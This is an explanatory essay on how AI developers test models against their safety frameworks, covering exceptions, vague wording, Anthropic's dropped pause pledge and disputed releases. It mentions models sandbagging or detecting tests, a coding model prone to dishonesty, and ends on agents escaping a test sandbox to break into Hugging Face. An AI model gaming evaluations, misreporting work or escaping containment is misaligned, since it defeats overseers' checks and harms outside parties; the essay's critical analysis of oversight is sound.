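# Exceptions and developer-run tests in the evaluation and release of AI models

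## How developers test and release AI models, and where exceptions enter

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They look mainly for the ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, to break into well-defended computer systems, or to automate AI research. The harms they have in mind are very large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, uses the term "severe harm" for outcomes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

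A developer's safety framework is its published set of rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. Only seven contain a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California law now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. OpenAI keeps a separate document for its legal duties.

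The company that writes these rules also runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

### From the rules to the release

OpenAI's framework is a convenient guide because it covers the whole sequence. However, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews proposed changes to its rules for testing and releasing models and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

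Engineers then train a model. Someone has to decide whether the rules apply to it, and at OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Staff run automated tests on every model the rules cover. For each test, they have set in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The group can also ask for slower and costlier work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get harmful help from the model.

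Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out the best a model can do through prompts, tools, retries or extra training. OpenAI aims to test at the highest settings, using a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later achieve.

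Staff write up the scores in a report, and the Safety Advisory Group compares them with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and one at the Critical level opens a new route. OpenAI also allows for "holistic judgment" about the evidence, so the scores alone do not decide the outcome. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways harm could occur, choose safeguards against each (refusal training, monitoring, limits on who gets access) and decide how to check that the safeguards work. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stricter conditions.

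All of this is advice to OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate, who makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group and can act without it, and under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, internal specialists draft the risk assessment, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

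Finally, the developer writes a system card, a report on tests and safeguards that it publishes with the model. The developer also decides what to leave out.

Real releases are less tidy than this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own employees (internal deployment), and another before it reaches the public. The post also says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" by the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for reviewing every covered deployment. The difference could be loose drafting in a blog post or a change in who has to be consulted.

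Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a model called Astra did well enough in OpenAI's early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model. It had not yet made a final determination. Under the 2025 framework, if a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The consequences are quite different when OpenAI only cannot rule out that level, and its own staff and leadership decide which finding applies.

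### Carve-outs, waivers and developer-run tests

A carve-out is a written exception to a rule for a model, activity or situation. For example, a developer's framework might require a biology test before every release except those to fewer than 100 customers. The developer could then release a model to 90 customers without the test and still comply with the framework.

A waiver is a decision not to apply a rule in a single case. Suppose Larch has no such exception, the biology test won't finish until Tuesday, and the chief executive releases the model on Friday anyway. The rule still applies to the next model. An outsider can find the carve-out by reading the framework, but needs an internal record or someone who was present for the decision to find the waiver.

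A test is developer-run if the company that built the model designs, runs or scores it. For example, Larch's staff write 200 questions about breaking into computer networks, put them to Larch's model and mark the answers. The test would still be developer-run if a university had written the questions and Larch had only marked the answers.

Actual frameworks allow exceptions at several of the steps above. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for adapted versions of a model already placed below the High level. If it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, it brings in outside testers "when available and feasible". It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that it says so publicly and meets some other conditions. Most of these exceptions have an obvious practical reason. For example, a company that repeated every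 test for every small update would have little time for other work. But letting the company also decide when an exception applies is a problem.

### What can go undetected

A model passes a test for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge of bomb-making, by scoring low. Anything that makes it perform worse, including a clumsy prompt or a missing tool, therefore favors release.

Larch might withhold its results or present them misleadingly. For example, it might run the network test ten times, find that the model scores above the threshold twice, and report only the average in the system card. The full figures would still be on Larch's servers, so an investigator with access to them could find the discrepancy.

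Larch might also tune the test so that the model passes. Its staff might allow one attempt per question where a determined attacker would make fifty, or drop questions they now consider unfair. Every number in the system card would still be accurate. If the staff chose the weak set-up from the start, Larch's files contain no worse result for an investigator to find, so someone has to test the model again and try harder.

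The model may also game the test, in which case Larch has hidden nothing and may be as badly misled as everyone else. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness" and its deliberate underperformance "sandbagging" (the second term also covers a developer who sets up a test to produce a low score). OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research area, and plans either to find a method of elicitation that overcomes the problem or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. Anthropic declines to give guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

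### Why shading and tuning need no bad faith

Developers can withhold results or tune a test even when everyone involved is sincere. Testing involves dozens of small choices about retries, tools, borderline answers and when to stop, and most of them have several defensible answers. The company making those choices would also be hurt by a delay. If a result would stop a launch, people will naturally look for a flaw in the test, and they will often find one, because most tests have flaws. A result that lets the launch proceed is much less likely to get the same scrutiny, so the errors will tend to favor release.

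Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, gives a personal account of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old version, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed certain high thresholds, while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

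Karnofsky was defending the removal of those obligations, which gives him a reason to stress the damage they did. But his account is awkward for an employee to volunteer, and it matches one of the company's own justifications for the rewrite. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes that justification, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky's account is evidence of pressure, but not that the pressure changed any particular result.

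Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, uses the same testimony to argue for a different remedy. She and Karnofsky agree about the incentive but disagree about whether a company can be trusted to manage it. Karnofsky wants to reduce the penalty for an honest finding, so that a company can admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop work. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls for independent verification that developers follow their rules, and for standards that the developers did not write.

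### The case for letting developers test their own models

Even Gallagher grants that there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead, because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep pace. A good test also needs things that only the developer has on hand, including a version of the model with its refusals removed, which is dangerous to share. Speed matters too. OpenAI now releases models so often that it relies on automated tests to keep up, and Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. Some details should also stay private, because a published account of exactly where a model helped with a pathogen would be useful to people who want to cause harm.

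Developers do not always judge in their own favour. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra based on its own preliminary tests. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

These are good reasons for developers to run tests, but much weaker reasons for them to have the final say on the results. Knowing the model helps a company find its abilities, but the company still has an interest in the answer. Secrecy is a reason to choose outsiders carefully and bind them to confidentiality. Anthropic proposes roughly this for its external reviewers, who would see reports with almost nothing blacked out. This is difficult in practice because, as Anthropic points out, no well-established organisations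 or procedures for such reviews exist yet.

### How firmly a case stands

Accusations about testing vary considerably in quality, so each case from here on has one of three labels and the developer's reply.

"Admitted by the developer" means that the company itself has acknowledged the fact. Anthropic's (2026) policy history includes an October 2024 entry that lists where the company had fallen short of its own rules. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and counting the best answer. Anthropic said that the shortfalls posed minimal risk and that the delay had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The admission establishes that the shortfalls happened, but the claim that they did little harm is still only Anthropic's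 assessment.

A fact is "shown by documents" if a reader can establish it from written records. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classed as High in cybersecurity. For that level, the Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against a misaligned model (one that might cause harm on its own initiative) before large-scale internal use. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods. The documents therefore show what OpenAI did, but whether it broke its rule is disputed. Even if it did, it disclosed the relevant facts in its own report, so this is hard to call concealment.

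"Alleged and disputed" covers claims that the developer contests and that cannot be settled from public records. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied, and later added that it had carried out further evaluations before launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update. Gallagher infers that the public had been using an unannounced new model for those seven days. The timing fits her account, but confirming which model was running would require access to Google's internal records.

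## Reading a safety framework for exceptions and changes

Most exceptions in a safety framework are not labeled as exceptions. They appear in footnotes, in threshold definitions, or in the choice between "will" and "may". The easiest ones to spot concern what other companies do.

### Clauses about rivals

In a section headed "Marginal risk", OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in response to a less careful rival. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

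These conditions limit OpenAI somewhat, since the public would at least learn of the change, but OpenAI does the confirming and judging itself. Under a less conspicuous passage in the framework, the Safety Advisory Group also weighs "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, when it decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are good enough. That passage includes none of the conditions above, and a reader can't tell from the text whether OpenAI intends them to apply there too.

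Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in a footnote until 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes it from version 2.2. If a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government, whereas OpenAI promised to stay ahead of the rival.

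Other companies build the comparison into the threshold, so they never need to invoke an exception. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". If a competitor's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model doesn't cross the threshold, however dangerous it is. According to Stelling and colleagues, the third version of Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk relative to competitors. They found no such provision in the second version.

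These exceptions have a sensible rationale. If a model adds nothing to what an attacker can already do, withholding it protects nobody, and a careful company that stops alone may lose ground to a careless one. But each release can raise the baseline against which the next is judged. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to release models that add up to 10% to the existing total risk. If every release adds the full 10%, the total more than doubles after eight releases, though each increase looks modest. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would stop this if every developer made it, because the company with the weaker safeguards could never lower them further. But a single rival without such a rule can adopt very weak safeguards, which lets every other developer lower theirs to just above that level.

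A comparison with a fixed date avoids this defect. OpenAI's High threshold for biology measures how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021, so competitors' later releases can't change the baseline.

### Optional wording and safeguards to come

When a framework says a developer "may" do something, it permits the action without committing the developer to it. OpenAI's advisory group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence it receives, and OpenAI describes its published list of safeguards as examples rather than a "definitive checklist". xAI's framework says the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks it considers "material and unjustifiable", so xAI would comply with that sentence whether or not it shut the system down.

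Optional wording is much easier to notice with two versions side by side. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, which allowed a direct comparison. (A safety case, in the table below, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.)

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
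| xAI, telling law enforcement | a commitment to notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI, outside testers | a commitment to outside testing of safeguards | "we may also provide" fuller versions of publications to vetted testers |
| Google DeepMind, safety cases | "will be updated" through testing and revised threat models | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, speeding up AI research | acceleration from "2020–2024 rates", with doubling as the example | acceleration from "historical rates" |
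| Google DeepMind, who reviews | three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |

The documents show that the wording changed, but not that either company became less careful in practice. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could improve its internal processes while simplifying what it publishes. Neither company clearly justified its revisions, so the researchers had little basis for judging whether that had happened.

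Ambiguity can have the same effect as "may", because the company supplies the reading, as OpenAI did in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

A developer can also leave itself room by promising safeguards that don't exist yet. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt work on a Critical model until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Read alone, this rule lets the company resume work once it has written a specification. Elsewhere the framework sets a stronger condition, that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but it doesn't describe what would meet that condition.

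Anthropic did something similar with its AI Safety Levels, the tiers of safeguards (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on) that it matched to increasingly dangerous models. It defined the first ones in detail and, as it explained in 2026, "intentionally left the later ASLs" largely undefined. This was reasonable, because nobody could say in 2023 exactly what a model several generations away would need. But a promise of this kind is hard to evaluate when the company makes it and may turn out to be impossible to keep, as Anthropic later decided was the case with its own.

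### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. To assess what the twelve published frameworks commit their companies to do, they drew up 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving higher scores for firm promises than for discretionary ones. One researcher did the initial scoring for three groups and another scored governance. Two others then checked the results for consistency.

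The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would have scored 51%.

That last figure, 51%, is probably the most useful, because AI companies have already written every clause that counts toward it, whereas a low score against nuclear power could just mean that AI risk management is young. However, 24 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five leading developers. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company further from the frontier may find it easier to publish an ambitious promise because it is less likely to have to carry it out.

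An assessment of twelve safety frameworks found that most companies hedge their commitments to pause and leave the final decision to executives. No company scored above 50% for a clear policy of stopping when its safeguards fall short, but nine scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to proceed. A reader can therefore often find out who will make the decision, but not what evidence would require them to stop.

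Internal audit, in which independent employees check the work of the people managing a risk, was mostly missing. Seven companies scored 0%, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. (One passage in the paper puts the number at nine, but the other five companies all scored above zero.) Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's ordinary internal audit. It is unclear whether those auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed the procedure. Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

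The study has several limits, most of which the paper states. The scores are based on published text, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a sparse document. They also measure whether a process was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn credit for a clearly defined capability threshold that was far too high. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that shares some authors with the study. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped write the G42 framework, which finished third.

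Small differences between companies' scores mean little. The paper gives G42's governance score as 38% in one place and 42% in another, and OpenAI's as 35% and 39%. A one-point lead for Anthropic is therefore uninformative, especially since the score applies to a policy that Anthropic has since replaced. The finding that no company comes close to 51% is much more reliable.

### What OpenAI's framework allows

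A scorecard shows how much a framework covers. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), from the Australian National University, MIT FutureTech, Vanderbilt University and other institutions, examined the narrower question of what OpenAI's framework obliges anyone to do. Their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, takes its method from affordance theory, which studies the actions an object makes possible for its users.

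Coggins and colleagues took clauses addressed to OpenAI's chief executive, its Safety Advisory Group and its board committee, and sorted them by strength. A clause can demand or refuse an action, in which case the person must comply. It can also request, encourage or discourage an action, or merely allow one. For example, under the framework the board "may reverse a decision" by the company's leadership "where necessary", and they classed this as a request for the board to step in.

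The analysis found no demands in the framework and one refusal, which denies the advisory group the power to "filibuster". This is the firmest clause in the analysis, and it constrains the people responsible for safety advice.

This result is striking, but the argument for it proves less than the paper's title suggests. Coggins and colleagues say that the framework cannot require anything, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of every voluntary policy, so it can't help a reader tell a strong framework from a weak one. The clause-by-clause reading is more informative because it shows that the chief executive could overrule the safety recommendation even if everyone at OpenAI followed the document exactly.

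Coggins and colleagues also compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 AI risk categories and found that it calls for systematic evaluation in only three. However, OpenAI wrote the framework for catastrophes, and the catalogue includes risks such as unfair discrimination and environmental damage. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI tests for bias and several other problems separately.

The team also concluded that the framework encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. OpenAI removed the Medium and Low levels from the 2025 version because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* explains the change better. Under the first version, everyone already accepted the release of Medium models, and OpenAI had released its o1 model with that rating. Removing the label therefore didn't permit anything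 new, but it took away a rough scale that outsiders could use to track a model's approach to High.

Finally, Coggins and colleagues say that OpenAI's chief executive co-leads the board committee that oversees his decisions. They cite the company's 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, which can't show who was on it when they wrote the paper.

A third assessment, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is more favorable about the document's structure and praises the framework for addressing misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't say how confident it must be that its safeguards work. This conclusion doesn't consider what frameworks have achieved inside companies, and some evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

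Holden Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making its models harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help). In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says the work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant without a public goal that leadership supported. He has a stake in the policy, but he gives a plausible account of how a framework can change what a company does even if nobody outside could enforce it.

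### Changing the rule instead of breaking it

The clauses discussed so far leave the rule in place, but a developer can also amend its framework to remove the rule, and then it needs no exception. The post *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which already allowed any change "approved by the Board of Directors" through much the same procedure as today's. This clause specifies who must approve a change but doesn't limit what they can change or when.

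Some amendments remove a whole category of risk. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics. It recorded and explained both changes, so readers can judge its reasoning. It argued that persuasion did not meet its new definition of severe harm and mostly needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle the risk through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

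The case of xAI is harder to judge. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. xAI released Grok 4 in July, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report, relying on the website AI Lab Watch, that Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those in the draft. Only the timing suggests that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, and Stelling and colleagues record no explanation from the company.

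Anthropic faces a similar complaint about May 2025, when it issued version 2.2 of its policy, activated its ASL-3 protections and released Claude Opus 4. The complaint is that, shortly before the release, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights, the files that contain a trained model. Karnofsky's account partly supports this. He writes that there was "confusion" about whether the ASL-3 standard covered skilled employees with authorised access. He thinks the stricter goal was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably meets the weaker one. His account doesn't describe the rewording, so we can't tell from it whether Anthropic lowered the standard or clarified it. Even a clarification deserves a close look if it comes just before a launch and makes the launch easier.

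Companies can also split their promises between two documents. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says it uses to address the requirements of California and other jurisdictions. It calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary". OpenAI (2026) did the same in May, announcing a document that applies "relevant parts" of its Preparedness Framework to its legal duties. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law.

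This arrangement is legitimate, since a company may reasonably want to promise more than the law requires without risking a fine each time it falls short. But it means a regulator may not be able to enforce a promise in the better-known document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has its own section on updates and approvals, so readers have two sets of amendments to follow.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

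Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed Anthropic's commitment to pause or slow down when its safeguards fell short. Anthropic now keeps one list of measures it plans to take whatever others do, and another of measures it recommends to the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

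Anthropic gives several reasons. It had expected the thresholds to show clearly when to warn governments, but found them ambiguous. In biology, quick tests couldn't establish how high the risk was, and stronger models had appeared by the time longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly. One company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for the most capable models. The research institute RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

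Anthropic says it could have avoided the problem by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. According to GovAI's summary, the company's main argument is that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross two of the higher thresholds within about two years, one for weapons and one for automated AI research. He saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed thieves by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something with much the same effect. Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company",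 with little benefit to the public. He felt this pressure when judging safeguards as well as capabilities, and it was tempting to conclude that the protections were on track to be strong enough.

He adds that the pledge was never absolute. METR's original proposal for such policies, which he worked on in 2023, suggested an escape clause for a company whose competitors raced ahead. A company using the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its development was no longer safe.

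Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed that clause, but decided against it. He expected that no one would be alarmed, and that other developers would learn they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient. Running two incompatible plans in the meantime would also have confused staff. Anthropic therefore changed the policy openly and in advance, which he regards as more principled. If Anthropic does go ahead with a high-risk model, it must still explain in its risk report how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to alert the public.

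Critics answered Karnofsky in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that they should hold it to account. This commenter argued that Anthropic never committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time", and that the policy could have said so if the promise had always depended on what competitors did. Another said the change broke "a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also discusses whether Anthropic benefited from people who relied on its commitments, and notes that Karnofsky had not yet joined the company when it made them.

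Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He also says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Karnofsky has a good case that the old rule was a bad one for a company acting alone, because it penalized the company for an honest finding. The critics reasonably object that Anthropic let people treat the rule as firmer than it was. Accepting his argument about incentives doesn't resolve their concern about trust, and if anything strengthens it, because the same commercial pressure will affect whatever Anthropic promises next. Anthropic deserves credit for announcing the change and defending it at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained revisions elsewhere.

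### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

When OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, none of its models was at the Critical level, and it expected to update the framework before one was. OpenAI warned about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August 2026, one day after reaching the conclusion behind the warning. It announced the rewrite of the framework later that month, weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

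OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by early October 2026, so the version of 15 April 2025 is still the one to read. OpenAI had planned to settle its rules for the most dangerous models before it had such a model, but it is now writing them with a particular model in mind. Real evidence may well help it write better rules. But OpenAI also knows which rules would get in its way, so it will be worth comparing the old and new texts line by line.

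### A short checklist

- Note the version and date, then compare the text with the previous version. Look for weaker verbs, missing numbers and missing risk categories, and check whether the company released a major model within a few weeks of the change.
- Search for "may", "could", "as appropriate" and "where feasible". For each one, ask whether the company would break the rule by doing nothing.
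- Find out what each threshold compares the model with. A fixed year is safer than "widely available" tools or other companies' models.
- Search for "marginal", "incremental" and "other developers". Write down the conditions for lowering safeguards and who decides that the company has met them.
- Go to the highest danger level and see whether the safeguards for it exist on paper. If they don't, check what the company must stop doing in the meantime and what allows it to start again.
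- Suppose that the safety team objects to a release, and follow the objection through the document until someone has the power to stop the release or to overrule the team.
- Look for a second framework written for regulators, and check which of the promises appear in both.

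## Deciding which models and which work the rules cover

A developer can place a model outside even a strict framework without a written exception. It can describe the model as an update to one it has already tested, as an experiment, as too weak to count as "frontier" (among the most capable models in existence), or as a research model that only its own staff will use. Any of these descriptions can be accurate, but the developer often chooses one before running the tests that would show whether it is.

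### When an update needs new tests

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google assesses the risks of a new frontier model for its first release outside the company. It assesses a later version only if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", because such a change could undermine the earlier case for calling the risk acceptable. Staff use benchmarks and other routine tests to decide whether an update qualifies. The framework sets no numerical threshold for a "material" increase and no deadline for the new assessment.

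This rule is at issue in Google's update of 12 February 2026 to Deep Think, a setting that makes its Gemini models work harder on difficult problems. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* called it "a major upgrade". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. 9to5Google (2026) reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified the higher score.

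That comparison exaggerates the effect of the update. The results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* shows that the 31.1% belongs to Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary thinking mode. The gap therefore includes both the effect of Google's February changes and the benefit of using Deep Think at all. A fair test would compare the new Deep Think with the old one. Still, it is hard to advertise a major upgrade while maintaining that performance did not materially increase. Although solving puzzles is harmless in itself, Google's rule uses general performance as a cue to check for dangerous abilities.

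Google had some basis for its first explanation, that the mode ran on the already tested Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) had described Deep Think as "an optional setting" of that model. But Google DeepMind had published a separate card for an earlier version of the mode, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reported that Google later said the added capability did not technically trigger the framework's requirements, but that it had done extra testing anyway.

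Gallagher's claim that users had already spent a week with an unannounced new model is an inference by the Midas Project, a campaign group, but Google's launch post supports it better than the timing does. The post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, referred to the previous week's Deep Think update and introduced 3.1 Pro as "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible". Google's product page now calls that February update Gemini 3.1 Deep Think.

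Google's first answer could still be true in a loose sense. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that 3.1 Pro is based on 3 Pro, so a mode that ran on the new model also ran, indirectly, on the old one. But if that were enough for the old evaluations to apply, Google could use a single round of tests for a long line of successors.

The same card reports a full evaluation under the framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode". Gemini 3.1 Pro reached none of the capability thresholds, which Google calls critical capability levels. In cybersecurity it did better than Gemini 3 Pro and reached the alert threshold, the score that calls for closer study. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached that threshold, and Deep Think added nothing further. On a set of AI research tasks, the average score, normalised to human performance, rose from 1.04 to 1.27. The model also succeeded almost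 every time on three tests of situational awareness (what a model can work out about its own circumstances) that no earlier model had consistently solved.

Some results relevant to danger changed, but not by enough to cross a threshold. The card doesn't date the tests, so readers can't tell which ones Google finished before 12 February. Documents show how large the upgrade was and that its safety results came out a week later. Whether Google broke its own rule is disputed, and the answer depends on a word that Google didn't define.

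Google could have given a better defence for treating a mode as already tested. Mowshowitz quotes an argument that developers should measure a model with a very good harness and a large compute budget, perhaps $1,000 on a problem set. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, it would have learned little from testing a later mode that only ran the same model with more computation. I find this persuasive when only the mode changes, but it doesn't help if Google also changed the underlying model. Mowshowitz concluded that the jump made more sense once he knew about 3.1 Pro.

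### "Experimental", "not frontier" and "only for coding"

Two releases from spring 2025 are older examples of the same problem. According to press reports at the time, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card and said the release was experimental. In April, OpenAI reportedly released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said it was not a frontier model. The missing reports don't prove that either company skipped the tests.

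"Experimental" is a weaker reason for an exception than "not frontier." It describes how finished a product is, which has little to do with whether it could help someone build a weapon. A model weaker than one already on the market, by contrast, probably adds little risk. But "not frontier" is a claim about the model's abilities, and outsiders need the test results to check it.

xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher writes, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, above the limit. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may matter more in a model that carries out tasks on its own, as coding models increasingly do. Her objection is strong because a coding model that misreports what it has done can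 leave its user with software that nobody has properly checked.

### Models that stay inside the company

Google's framework ties its first risk assessment to release outside the company. Once a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google requires safeguards against that misuse "only for external deployment, not further development". For models that could speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards before large-scale internal use. These rules come from version 3.0, which applied in February, before Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 in April 2026.

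The distinction makes sense if the danger is a malicious customer, because a model without customers doesn't carry that risk. It makes much less sense if the model might cause harm on its own initiative, since it can do that from inside the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists safeguards for this second danger, but only for large-scale internal use. A research model with a few users could fall short of that threshold even if those users run thousands of copies of it.

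An internal model can also affect public products. For example, developers sometimes train one model on the output of another, which may pass on unwanted behavior. The effects of internal models were a current concern in July 2026, when a model that OpenAI never meant to release had the main role in a break-in at another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (models that use tools and work on their own) got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI admitted the main facts on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report.

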